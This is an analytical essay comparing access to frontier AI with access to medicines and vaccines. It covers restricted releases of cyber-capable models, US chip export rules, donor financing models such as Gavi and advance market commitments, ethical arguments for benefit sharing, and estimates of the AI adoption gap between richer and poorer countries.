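In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company offered it only to selected organisations so that they could repair their systems before attackers had anything similar. Leicht writes that only American companies were on the list. OpenAI also limited the release of a comparable model, GPT-5.5-Cyber.

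Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June and found that Mythos was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting flaws, but that the practical gain in finding them was unclear. So Anthropic had some reason for caution, though a company also benefits when people think the model it sells is extraordinarily powerful.

The public waited about two months for most of the restricted model's abilities, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, on 9 June. Fable's safeguards pass some requests to a weaker model, so a customer whose request looks like hacking may not get Fable's answer. The remaining restrictions probably matter most to people who work in computer security.

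Later models may take longer to be released, or may not be released at all. Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Neither company has announced that it will stop releasing new models.

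### Scarcity and danger

Governments rationed Covid-19 vaccines because there were too few. Each vaccinated person was also a little less likely to infect others, so wider access made nearly everyone safer. By contrast, giving more people access to a dangerous AI model can make everyone less safe, even if compute is plentiful.

Suppose a model is worth $500 a year to a typical user, and one user in ten million would use it for an attack that does $20 billion of damage. The expected harm is $2,000 per user, four times the benefit, so the developer should not release the model to everyone. If checks on customers keep out nine-tenths of the attackers, the expected harm falls to $200 and it makes sense to serve the people who pass. Better checks or defences would change this calculation, but more data centres would not.

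Who should get access first also depends on why access is limited. People at high risk from the virus had the strongest claims to scarce vaccines, but when a model is dangerous, developers have to consider who can be trusted with it. A hospital in Nairobi may be as trustworthy as one in Ohio, but an American company will find the one in Ohio easier to check. If developers check only customers they already know well, they will exclude much the same countries as high prices would, even though wealth has nothing to do with the danger.

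People without access to a restricted model such as Mythos still get some protection from it. When a company uses Mythos to fix a flaw in a widely used program, a hospital in Nairobi can install the update too. But nobody will have used Mythos to check software that a local firm wrote for Kenyan hospitals.

### The American chip rule

A country could try to reduce its dependence on foreign developers by building its own data centres. But it would almost certainly need American chips, and a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 makes them harder to obtain in five countries. The rule followed reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based computing company, had passed more than $7.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese firms (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

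The first part of the rule covers remote access. The United States already banned sales of its most advanced chips to China, but a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in a data centre in a country such as Malaysia. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* explains that American officials had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies getting round the ban on shipments.

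Anyone who supplies advanced chips now needs a licence if they know a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rule applies worldwide. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", equal to about 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which is a small number for frontier AI. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

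The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the final customers are. The rule describes these countries as having a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access*. Buyers headquartered in the United States are exempt if the seller reports the shipment. Amazon can therefore equip a data centre in São Paulo without a licence, but a Brazilian university or company has to wait for the US government's decision to get the same chips.

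People in the five countries can still use ChatGPT or rent compute from an American cloud company. The rule mainly affects who owns the data centres, and so who can keep running if an American company or official cuts off the service. Its effect will depend on how quickly the US government grants licences, and there is no record of that yet. The government skipped the usual consultation before the rule took effect (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*), so the rule may still change after the comment period ends in January 2027.

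The four South-East Asian governments have reacted cautiously so far. Thailand said it was prepared and would look more closely at data centres, Indonesia was reviewing the rule, and Singapore defended its reputation while asking American officials for details. Malaysia had already begun checking whether companies had re-exported chips.

For most other countries, the rule is milder than an earlier plan, the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled the export of some model weights. The new rule formally abolishes most of that plan, which the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 it wouldn't enforce.

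India's vaccine restrictions and the American chip rule have different aims. India wanted to keep doses for its own people, and exports resumed once it had enough. The United States wants to keep computing power from a rival, so making more chips will not end its restrictions.

### Will access become selective?

Leicht argues that security, scarce compute and government control will together end the period when anyone with a credit card could use the best models. He expects a new model to go first to American security agencies, then to trusted companies that can repair the flaws it finds, and then to firms that pass strict checks. Everyone else would get it some months later through limited products such as chatbots. Unlimited access would come only when the next generation of models was going through the same stages.

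Much of what has happened since fits this forecast. The American government barred foreign users from Fable and Mythos, the kind of political control he feared. Fable's safeguards resemble the limited products he predicted, and the debate over keeping models internal goes further than he expected.

But the public got Fable 5 within about two months of hearing about Mythos, and Anthropic has since released several better models. In early December 2026 the best open-weight model was only about three months behind the best public closed one. OpenAI and Google have also made basic plans cheaper in India and Indonesia. So far, selective access has mostly meant a short delay for ordinary users, with tighter limits on the most dangerous uses. The delay would become much longer if developers stopped releasing their strongest models or if new open-weight models stopped coming out.

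Leicht's argument also matters less to people who don't need the best model. Writing in The Straits Times, Zenobia Chan (2026) argues in *For South-east Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* that most users in the region care more about whether a model is affordable, works in their language and stays available. A stronger model that performs badly in Thai or Khmer may be of little use to a local clinic. But she agrees that countries that are neither American adversaries nor priority markets may face delayed releases or restricted features.

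Leicht suggests that America's allies offer American technology companies cheap electricity for data centres in return for a contractual guarantee of access to frontier models. If the companies broke the agreement, the host country could cut off the power, leaving them with expensive buildings they could not use. He thinks the companies would therefore lobby Washington against any restriction that put their investment at risk.

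Such a deal might work for a country with plenty of cheap power, but few low-income countries have that to offer. The deal would also be weakest in a crisis. COVAX had contracts with the Serum Institute, which wanted to sell, but it could not get its doses until the Indian government allowed their export.

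## Who should pay for those who cannot?

Most low-income countries have little to bargain with, and many of their patients could not pay even $45 a year for HIV drugs. Governments of richer countries have paid for much of their treatment. This aid has saved millions of lives, but donors can withdraw it within days, as the United States showed in January 2025. No aid of comparable size exists for AI.

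### Grants for HIV treatment

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria collects money from governments and private donors and gives it to national health programmes. It has paid out more than $65 billion since 2002, according to the United Nations' *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025). Each country designs its own programme, independent experts review it, and further payments depend on whether the programme meets its targets.

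PEPFAR, the US government's own HIV programme, is larger. President George W. Bush launched it in 2003, and it has since spent more than $100 billion. In 2024 it supported treatment for about 20 million people, nearly two-thirds of everyone on HIV drugs.

*HIV Development Assistance and Adult Mortality in Africa* (Bendavid, Holmes and colleagues, 2012) compared nine African countries that PEPFAR had chosen for intensive support with 18 that it had not. Between 2004 and 2008, an adult's odds of dying were about 16 per cent lower in the chosen countries, or roughly 740,000 fewer deaths. The study counted deaths from every cause, so if PEPFAR had saved HIV patients by drawing nurses away from everyone else, the figures would have included the extra deaths.

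PEPFAR did not choose its countries at random, so deaths might have fallen faster there even without the program. But within Tanzania and Rwanda, deaths also fell more in districts where PEPFAR was more active, which makes that less likely.

### Buying vaccines together

Gavi combines the orders of dozens of lower-income countries, so a manufacturer can plan for one large order instead of many small ones. Countries pay part of the cost, and their share rises as they get richer. Gavi has helped vaccinate more than a billion children since 2000. The price of its five-in-one childhood vaccine fell from more than $3 a dose in the mid-2000s to under $1 in 2017, partly because the large orders had attracted new Indian manufacturers.

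Gavi also found a way to spend donors' money before it arrived. Governments sign binding pledges to pay over 10 to 20 years, and the World Bank helps turn those pledges into bonds. Investors buy the bonds, which gives Gavi the cash immediately, and the governments' later payments repay the investors. According to the United Nations, this nearly doubled Gavi's funding in its first five years.

The UN report suggests similar bonds for AI, particularly for data centres. They look like a poor match. It makes sense to pay for a vaccine over 20 years because a child vaccinated this year may be protected for life. But AI chips may be out of date in five years, and donors would still be paying for them long after the data centre had replaced them.

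Pooled purchasing itself is easier to copy. Participants at a November 2026 summit in Barbados proposed that governments, businesses and charities give countries a basic level of computing power through regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026) likewise proposes shared computing power with a voluntary trust fund or a system of credits.

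A joint order would probably get a better price than a small country could get alone. But it is unlikely to bring in new suppliers as Gavi's orders did, because the largest technology companies already want every advanced chip that manufacturers can make. The members would also have to agree on who uses the pool. Gavi can divide vaccines by counting the children in each country, but there is no equally obvious way to divide computing time between a university in Ghana and a start-up in Senegal.

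### Promising to buy a vaccine

A vaccine company has to build a factory before it sells a dose. Once the factory exists, a powerful buyer can push the price down to little more than the cost of making another dose, so the company never recovers what it spent on the factory. A company that expects this will build a small factory or none.

An advance market commitment deals with the problem by fixing the terms beforehand. In 2009 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion towards vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Companies that joined had to supply a set number of doses each year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 a dose. In return, they received a share of the $1.5 billion as a top-up on their early sales:

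company's share = (doses promised per year / 200 million) × $1.5 billion

GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, so each stood to get $225 million from the donors. This top-up added $3.50 a dose, bringing the price to $7 for about the first 64 million doses from each company. The remaining 236 million would sell for $3.50 or less, so each company would earn up to $1.275 billion over the whole contract, or $4.25 a dose. The top-up mainly covered the factory, and the lower price had to cover only running costs and a profit. Gavi and the countries themselves paid the $3.50, so the donors' $1.5 billion was only part of the bill.

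*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that the pneumococcal vaccines reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Those figures include vaccines that Gavi would probably have bought without the commitment. To judge the commitment's own effect, the paper compares pneumococcal vaccine with rotavirus vaccine, which became available at about the same time without a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster than rotavirus coverage did. A comparison with only one other vaccine is weak evidence, especially since rotavirus vaccine had supply problems of its own.

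The scheme also provides little evidence about whether such a promise can produce an invention, because GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished their vaccines by 2009 and expected to earn billions from them in rich countries. Médecins Sans Frontières complained that donors were overpaying two companies that needed no encouragement to invent. Donors bought mostly factory capacity, along with a contract that later manufacturers could join, as the Serum Institute of India did in 2020 at $2 a dose.

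Dennis and colleagues list schemes of this kind, which they call market-shaping initiatives, among the ways to widen access to AI. They would suit a product that companies could build but have little reason to, such as a medical assistant that works well in Hausa or Khmer. Donors could promise a top-up for each consultation, provided the assistant had passed a test. The main difficulty would be the test, because the pneumococcal scheme specified which strains a vaccine had to cover and could rely on the World Health Organization to check quality, but no organization checks AI in most languages. A UN scientific panel has urged countries to test models in their own languages, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). A ten-year contract would also be far too long, since a cheap general-purpose model might do the same job within two years.

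### Paying a flat fee

Australia instead agreed to pay the makers of the new hepatitis C drugs about A$1 billion (US$766 million) over five years from 2016, for as many courses as its patients needed. Treating another patient added nothing to the government's drug bill, so the government had no reason to limit treatment to the sickest, as many other countries did.

In *Universal Medicine Access through Lump-Sum Remuneration*, Moon and Erickson (2019) projected that Australia would treat about 104,000 people in those five years, at around $7,350 each. At the price they thought Australia would otherwise have paid, the same money would have treated some 93,000 fewer people, though that comparison depends on their estimate of a secret price. Roughly 90,000 people had actually started treatment by the end of 2020, so the cost per person was somewhat higher than projected. With a flat fee, the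 buyer bears the risk that too few patients come forward.

Louisiana signed a similar five-year deal with a Gilead subsidiary in 2019, covering prisoners and people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for Americans with low incomes. Auty and colleagues (2021), in *Medicaid Subscription-Based Payment Models*, found that prescriptions rose more than sixfold compared with what they would have expected without the deal. They found no change in Washington State, which adopted its own version that year. When its deal began, Louisiana also dropped its restrictions on who could be treated, which Washington had done earlier. Much of Louisiana's increase may therefore have come from dropping the restrictions, though the flat fee made that affordable.

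Governments can buy AI in much the same way. In 2025, for example, Estonia began giving secondary-school students access to an educational version of ChatGPT through a programme that the state and private companies fund together. A flat fee for unlimited use would be riskier for an AI developer than it was for Gilead, because heavy users of agents are expensive to serve. A cap on each user's usage would have little effect on schoolwork but a large effect on a software company.

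### The aid cuts of 2025

On 20 January 2025, President Trump ordered a 90-day pause in foreign aid. Stop-work orders followed within days, and clinics that depended on American money closed or sent staff home. The government later allowed some life-saving HIV treatment to continue, but many organisations had already lost the staff or payment systems they needed. By March the government had cancelled about 83 per cent of the programmes of USAID, the American aid agency, which had delivered much of PEPFAR's work. Britain, France and Germany were also cutting their aid budgets.

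Total health aid fell by about 21 per cent in one year, to $39 billion, according to the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation's *Financing Global Health 2025*. The Global Fund took back $1.4 billion from grants it had already approved. In November 2025 donors pledged $11.3 billion to the fund for the next three years, short of its $18 billion target.

Countries mostly tried to protect people already on HIV treatment, so prevention suffered first. UNAIDS estimated in late 2025 that 2.5 million people who had used preventive HIV drugs the year before had lost access to them because of the cuts. The resulting infections will take years to show up in death counts.

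Cavalcanti and colleagues (2025), in *The Lancet*, projected more than 14 million additional deaths by 2030 if the American cuts continued. The projection is based on how death rates varied with past USAID spending, and it assumes that nobody replaces the money. Some of the money has been replaced. For 2026 the US Congress approved about $9.4 billion for global health, far more than the administration had requested. The United States has also begun signing agreements under which countries take over more of the cost. Kenya's December 2025 agreement offers up to $1.6 billion over five years if Kenya raises its own health spending by $850 million. The death toll may therefore be well below 14 million, although approving money for 2026 does not by itself restore clinics that lost their nurses the year before.

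The gains that did not depend on further payments lasted best. Generic makers kept their licences and factories, and the price of HIV drugs stayed low. A subsidy for a hosted AI model lasts only as long as the donor keeps paying, so a donor who wants to widen access could instead fund open-weight models, local-language data or training, which users keep after the donor leaves.

### The proposed global fund for AI

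The proposal closest to the Global Fund is the Global Fund for AI, which UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out in the July 2025 report. It would collect voluntary contributions and spend them mainly in countries with almost no AI capacity. Each country would get a minimum of skills, compute, data and models, and a national strategy, which 84 per cent of the least developed countries lacked in 2024. The United Nations put the initial commitment at $1 billion to $3 billion, to help a first group of countries over two to four years.

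The Global Fund has spent about $3 billion in an average year. At the late-2026 rental price of $7.19 an hour for a B300 chip, that would rent about 1,500 eight-chip servers for four years, with nothing left for electricity, staff or training. The servers could support a lot of research and many small public services, but could not give several hundred million people regular use of a frontier model.

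The report also suggests that technology companies donate between 0.01 and 0.05 per cent of the value of certain digital transactions. Raising $1 billion a year would require $10 trillion of transactions at the lower rate, or $2 trillion at the higher one. The precedent is a charge on airline tickets that has raised more than $2.5 billion for Unitaid since 2006. But passengers must pay that charge, whereas a technology company could stop donating after a bad quarter.

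Like the Global Fund, the AI fund would tie payments to results, but results are harder to define for AI. A clinic can count the patients on treatment and test whether the virus is under control, but a country can publish an AI strategy without anybody benefiting. A better target might be the number of health workers who make fewer mistakes when they use an AI tool.

Progress on the global AI fund has been slow. Guterres promised to consult governments and possible funders, according to the United Nations. In February 2026 he asked for $3 billion at a summit in New Delhi (UN News, *From India, Guterres calls for $3 billion fund*, 2026), and in July he said he would soon present recommendations (Eastleigh Voice, *UN chief António Guterres calls for Global AI Fund*). In late November the fund was still a proposal, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December.

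American support for a fund looks unlikely, even though a fund would hand out money rather than regulate AI. *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (Center on International Cooperation, 2026) reports that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the Security Council in September 2026 that international dialogue on AI must not "drift toward global governance". The next obvious occasion to agree on a fund is the UN's second dialogue on AI governance in May 2027 (Brookings, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*).

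Some smaller schemes do have money. The UN has a digital cooperation fund, but it mainly supports coordination, safeguards for public digital systems and open-source work (DCF, 2026). In January 2026 the Gates Foundation and OpenAI announced $50 million in funding, technology and support to bring AI to 1,000 African clinics and the communities around them by 2028, starting in Rwanda. India uses public money to subsidise computing for its researchers and start-ups. *Artificial Intelligence for the SDGs* (BMZ Digital.Global, 2026) reports that organisations that signed a 2025 declaration in Hamburg have trained more than 256,000 people and released open models for 61 African languages. These figures come from the signatories themselves and don't show how many of the people trained now use AI.

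Larger sums are often less certain. A 2025 summit resolved to set up a $60 billion AI fund for Africa, but the United Nations warns that several such announcements do not clearly identify where the money will come from.

### Inputs, access or proceeds

Dennis and colleagues sort proposals by whether the recipient gets the inputs for building AI, access to finished systems, or a share of the proceeds. The UN fund would mostly provide inputs. A subsidy for using models would provide access, and for this they cite Gavi as a precedent for donors paying across borders.

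The best-known plan for sharing proceeds is the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they become enormous. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) illustrates it with rates that rise in brackets, like income tax. A company would give nothing on profits up to 0.1 per cent of the world's economic output, 1 per cent on profits between 0.1 and 1 per cent of output, and much more on profits above that. World output is about $115 trillion, so a company with a $200 billion profit would pay 1 per cent of the $85 billion above the first $115 billion, or $850 million. Companies might sign because the promise costs them nothing today, but that also means a health ministry cannot budget for the money.

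Dennis and colleagues raise five objections to benefit sharing in general. One is that it may be redundant if markets spread AI anyway, though cheap chatbot plans in India are little evidence that they will do so in low-income countries. Another is that it may be intractable, because those who control the chips and models have little reason to share them. PEPFAR is an encouraging precedent because both American parties supported it for two decades, partly because it won friends for the United States, but it is less encouraging now that this consensus has ended.

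Sharing may also increase risks by giving more people dangerous capabilities or by speeding up a race between developers. This is the best reason to treat some forms of sharing differently. A tool that helps nurses spot pneumonia is much safer to give away than the weights of a model that can break into computer networks.

Geopolitics may hinder sharing, since states that compete over AI restrict the chips that a sharing scheme would need. A donor may also use access to coerce recipients. A government that wants influence may see this as an advantage of sharing, but one that wants help in order to become independent will see it as a reason to refuse.

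Dennis and colleagues advise governments and donors to begin with low-risk forms of sharing, such as internet connections and applications for health or education, and to negotiate the rest. This seems sensible and would help nurses and teachers a good deal, but it would not widen access to the most capable models.

### Does anyone owe this?

A donor who gives out of kindness may stop when they no longer feel generous. But if people in poor countries are owed a share of the benefits, stopping wrongs them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments that they are owed a share.

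The first argument starts from human rights. If people have a right to health, and a technology is necessary to secure it or is by far the best way to do so, they have a claim to that technology. This argument fits HIV drugs very well. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that AI is not yet necessary in this way for most purposes, and that the claim ends once people's basic needs are met.

The argument from beneficence has no such limit. If a developer can do enormous good with little sacrifice, it ought to. Philosophers disagree about what counts as a little sacrifice. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh judge the sacrifice relative to the good it does, so even a large sum can be minor. Others think its absolute size also matters, no matter how much other people would gain. Providing frontier AI can require a real sacrifice because compute is scarce.

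A child born in sub-Saharan Africa is 15 times as likely to die before the age of five as one born in a high-income country. Nobody deserves that, and many people think that luckier people should help put it right. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that this help should include technology and not only money, because technology has an unusually large effect on people's prospects and because rich countries are not sending enough money. The aid cuts of 2025 support the second point, but they also suggest that appeals to fairness have limited influence on those countries' governments.

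The argument from shared knowledge fits AI best. Every invention builds on centuries of other people's work, and AI developers depend on that work unusually directly because they train models on what others have written. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued that people do not owe payment for benefits they did not seek. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that developers actively collect this knowledge and sell products made from it. It is harder to show that *everyone* contributed, including small children and people on remote islands. Here they fall back partly on the idea that humanity owns the earth's resources in common, and partly on the practical argument that, since nobody can trace who contributed what, the safest way to repay contributors is to repay everyone.

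Finally, they argue from economic justice. Trade rules shape people's lives from birth and bind countries whether or not their people had much say in them. TRIPS is an example from medicine. If such a system is unfair, those who gain from it share a duty to fix it, and AI companies gain a great deal from it. Someone who thinks duties of justice hold only between citizens of the same state will reject this argument but may still accept the one from human rights.

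The five arguments place the duty on different parties. On one view of human rights, governments must act first, and the duty passes to richer states or capable companies only if those governments fail. On another, companies have duties from the start, with some freedom over how to fulfil them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh also leave open how much each person is owed, saying only that it must be something significant that the person is in a position to enjoy. A company could reply that a free chatbot already meets that standard, though it clearly does not for someone without an internet connection.

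### What would inventors lose?

The main opposing argument is that inventors have a right to the rewards of their work, and that those rewards pay for the next invention. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept much of this. They think inventors may deserve more than other people and reject only a claim to *exclusive* benefit. That leaves the practical question of how much research the world would lose if inventors earned less.

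Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, estimated how drug companies respond to a larger market. Richer markets may attract research, but good research also creates markets, so a simple comparison would mix up the two effects. To separate them, Acemoglu and Linn used changes in the age of the American population. As baby boomers aged, the market for drugs that middle-aged people take expanded for reasons unrelated to science. A 1 per cent increase in the potential market led to about 4 per cent more new non-generic drugs.

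That response is surprisingly large. If the number of drugs grows four times as fast as the money available, each drug earns less, and companies could not keep that up for long. Some of the effect may also come from research moving from young people's diseases to older people's, without much change in the total amount of research. *Market Size and Pharmaceutical Innovation* (Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues, 2015) used sales data from 14 countries and found a much smaller response, about 0.23 per cent.

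The choice between these figures matters a lot. Suppose a company expects 2 per cent of its revenue to come from low-income countries and loses all of that. In the last column, price cuts across the rich world instead cost it 30 per cent of its expected revenue.

| Response to a 1% larger market | New drugs lost if revenue falls by 2% | New drugs lost if revenue falls by 30% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.23% | 0.5% | 8% |
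| 4% | 8% | 76% |

If the lower figure is right, free copying in the poorest countries would barely reduce research. If the higher figure is right, research would fall noticeably, though the 76 per cent in the last column is so extreme that this figure surely cannot apply to large changes. The same findings help explain why companies developed so few drugs for tropical diseases, whose patients had little money.

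Lower profits may affect investment in frontier AI differently than in medicine, because AI developers also invest to keep up with rivals and governments invest for military reasons. But the poorest countries are a small part of the AI market too, so forgoing profit on them should do little to slow progress. Serving them at a loss could slow it more when each query uses scarce compute.

How a country gets access also affects the incentive to invent. A compulsory licence or a price cap can reduce the inventor's revenue, while a donor's purchase adds to it. *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy* (Finkelstein, 2004) found that when American policies made certain vaccines more profitable, companies began about two and a half times as many clinical trials for them. If a donor pays the full cost of a nurse's AI subscription in Malawi, the developer gains a customer and a slightly better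 reason to build something that works in Chichewa.

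## What keeps people out when the price is near zero?

Price is only one obstacle to getting a treatment or using AI. Some treatments cost health services very little but still reach only about a fifth of the people who could benefit. Free chatbots are available in most countries, yet people in richer countries are almost 1.8 times as likely to use AI as people in poorer ones.

### Three cheap treatments

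More than a billion adults have high blood pressure, which can cause strokes and heart attacks. Generic drugs such as amlodipine lower it, and a public programme that buys them in bulk may pay only a few dollars a year per patient. In 2021 the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, an international network of health researchers, combined 1,201 surveys covering 104 million people. It found that of every 100 women with high blood pressure in 2019, 59 knew they had it, 47 were being treated and 23 had it under control. For men the figures were 49, 38 and 18.

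Diagnosis is the largest obstacle, because high blood pressure usually has no symptoms and people learn they have it only when somebody measures it. But about half of the women on treatment still had high blood pressure. Some needed a higher dose or a second drug, and others did not take their pills every day. Cheap drugs can also be unavailable. The World Health Organization reported in 2025 that all its recommended blood-pressure drugs were generally available in only 28 per cent of low-income countries.

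Hepatitis C can go unnoticed for years. Governments that can buy generic versions of the cure pay as little as $60 a course. But by the end of 2022, only 36 per cent of people with chronic hepatitis C had been diagnosed and 20 per cent had been treated, according to the World Health Organization.

To find people with hepatitis C, Egypt tested almost 50 million people in seven months. In *Screening and Treatment Program to Eliminate Hepatitis C in Egypt*, Waked and colleagues (2020) put the cost at about $85 to find each infected person and $131 to find and cure one, so by then finding a patient cost nearly twice as much as treating one.

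Healthy people can take a daily pill to avoid catching HIV, and the generic costs about $40 a year. About 3.9 million people used preventive HIV drugs in 2024, nearly all of them pills, compared with a United Nations target of 21.2 million for 2025. A 2022 review in *The Lancet HIV* found that 41 per cent of users stopped taking the drugs within six months.

| Treatment | Approximate generic price | Share reached | Where most people are lost |
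|---|---|---|---|
| Blood-pressure drugs | A few dollars a year | 23% of women and 18% of men have it under control | Diagnosis, then weak or irregular treatment |
| Hepatitis C cure | $60 a course | 20% treated | Diagnosis |
| HIV-prevention pills | $40 a year | 18% of the UN target | Starting and continuing |

Health services pay these prices, but a patient who gets free pills may still have to pay for the bus to the clinic and lose a day's wages. Some people also have reasons not to take a free drug. Marrazzo and colleagues (2015) gave HIV-prevention pills or gel to women in South Africa, Uganda and Zimbabwe, but found the drug in no more than 30 per cent of blood samples, and the products did not reduce infections. Some of the women feared that anyone who saw the pills would think they had HIV.

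A different product can help where a lower price would not. In a later trial in South Africa and Uganda, none of the 2,134 young women who received lenacapavir injections caught HIV, compared with 16 of the 1,068 who received the standard pills.

### Is the gap in AI use growing?

Microsoft regularly estimates how many people aged 15 to 64 use generative AI, meaning tools such as chatbots that produce text or images. It compares the Global North, roughly the rich industrialised countries, with the Global South, which covers most of Africa, Latin America and developing Asia. The 2025 figures below come from Microsoft's *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026) and *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). The second report also gives the first-quarter figures, and the latest figures come from the Thai news site RYT9 (2026).

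| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in percentage points has grown in every period, but the ratio has hardly changed. In the second quarter of 2026, use rose by 1.3 points in the North and 0.8 in the South, which widened the gap. But the South started from a lower level, so its use grew by 5.2 per cent, compared with 4.7 per cent in the North, and the ratio narrowed slightly. That difference in growth is small enough to be due to rounding.

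Relative to its starting level, use grew by 11 per cent in the North and 9 per cent in the South. Microsoft's statement in May that adoption was growing more than twice as fast in the North is true only in percentage points. One would expect the gap in points to widen early on even if the South were following the same path a few years later, as in the two-curve example of a new treatment.

### How Microsoft estimates AI use

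Microsoft cannot count everyone who uses AI, so it starts with people on Windows computers who have agreed to share data. Misra, Wang and colleagues, in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, explain the calculation:

AI user share = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × mobile scaling factor

The first number comes from visits to sites such as ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and leaves out anyone with less than 90 minutes of recorded use in a month. The second is a factor between about 0.1 and 1, based on the number of PCs and tablets per working-age person. The third is based on the assumption that people divide their AI use between phones and computers as they do the rest of their web use.

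Suppose 30 per cent of a country's Windows users use AI and its computer factor is 0.2. Its estimated share of AI users on computers is then 6 per cent. If the mobile factor is 1.5, the estimated share on phones is 1.5 times that, or 9 per cent. Microsoft assumes that the two are independent, so about 0.5 per cent (0.06 × 0.09) use AI on both. Counting this overlap only once gives a total of 14.5 per cent.

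In this example, most users are on phones, and Microsoft has observed none of those phone users. That is a serious weakness in countries where many people have only a phone. These people may use AI less than computer owners do, or use it mainly through a messaging app, which data on computer visits to AI websites would not show.

Data are also thin for Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China. Where few people share their data, particularly in parts of Europe, Microsoft adjusts its estimates towards the world average. This probably makes some high-use countries look closer to the rest than they are.

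Small countries and those with little data share a regional figure for AI use. Burundi, Ethiopia, Uganda and others in East Africa all get 6.37 per cent. If that were right for Burundi, 55 per cent of its few internet users would be using AI, a higher share than in France, which is hard to believe.

Microsoft's estimates do not distinguish between a person who asks a free chatbot for a recipe and one who runs AI agents all day. They therefore measure the spread of AI in general and are weak evidence of who uses the most capable models.

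### Does income explain who uses AI?

Anthropic publishes a usage index for its own model, Claude. The index divides a country's share of Claude use by its share of the world's working-age population, so a country at 1 uses Claude in proportion to its working-age population. In September 2025, Anthropic put Singapore at 4.6, Canada at 2.9, Indonesia at 0.36, India at 0.27 and Nigeria at 0.2.

Anthropic found that countries with 1 per cent higher income per person had about 0.7 per cent higher Claude use per person. At that rate, a country with a tenth of another's income per person would use Claude about a fifth as much per person (10^(−0.7) ≈ 0.20).

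In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) reported no sign that low-use countries were catching up, while American states were converging quickly. It modelled the convergence with

next quarter's index = (this quarter's index)^β

where a β below 1 brings every state closer to 1. The estimate for β was about 0.77. At that rate, a state with twice the average use would fall to 1.4 times the average in about eight months. Anthropic concluded that use per person could be equal across the states in two to five years, whereas important technologies of the twentieth century took around half a century.

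This forecast relied on a change over three months. Random error can also make states appear to converge, because a state that happened to score too high in one quarter will probably score lower in the next. By March, Anthropic (2026) had revised the forecast to between five and nine years. Meanwhile, use had become slightly more concentrated across countries, with the 20 countries with the highest use per person accounting for 48 per cent of population-adjusted use, up from 45 per cent.

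*Australia tops Claude usage per capita, Anthropic says* (Tarre, 2026) reports that Australia came first in the June 2026 edition, with more than six times the use its population would predict. Singapore's figure the year before was 4.6 times, but Anthropic (2026) had since changed its methods, so comparing the two figures does not reliably show a trend.

### A dispute about middle-income countries

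Ilan Strauss of the AI Disclosures Project argues that income predicts AI use much less well in middle-income countries. *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* (Strauss, 2026) split the countries in Anthropic's data into three equal groups by income. Each 1 per cent of additional income went with 0.76 per cent more Claude use in the low-income group, 0.44 per cent more in the middle group and 0.63 per cent more in the high-income group. A companion essay, *What does Anthropic's Latest Economic Index Data Really tell us?* (2026), found that income explained only about 17 per cent of the variation in the middle group and concluded that the link there "largely evaporates".

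The link is still substantial at 0.44, since a country with twice the income uses Claude about 36 per cent more. Income also explains less of the variation within any group of countries with fairly similar incomes. The middle group contains far fewer people than readers might expect from its name, because China is missing from the data and Strauss counts India and Indonesia as low-income.

Between August and November 2025, median AI use grew by 26 per cent in high-income countries, 22 per cent in low-income countries and 14 per cent in middle-income countries. These figures, from Strauss's essay, are evidence against convergence. Strauss also suggests that middle-income countries are adopting AI beyond what their wealth predicts, which would be a reason to expect convergence.

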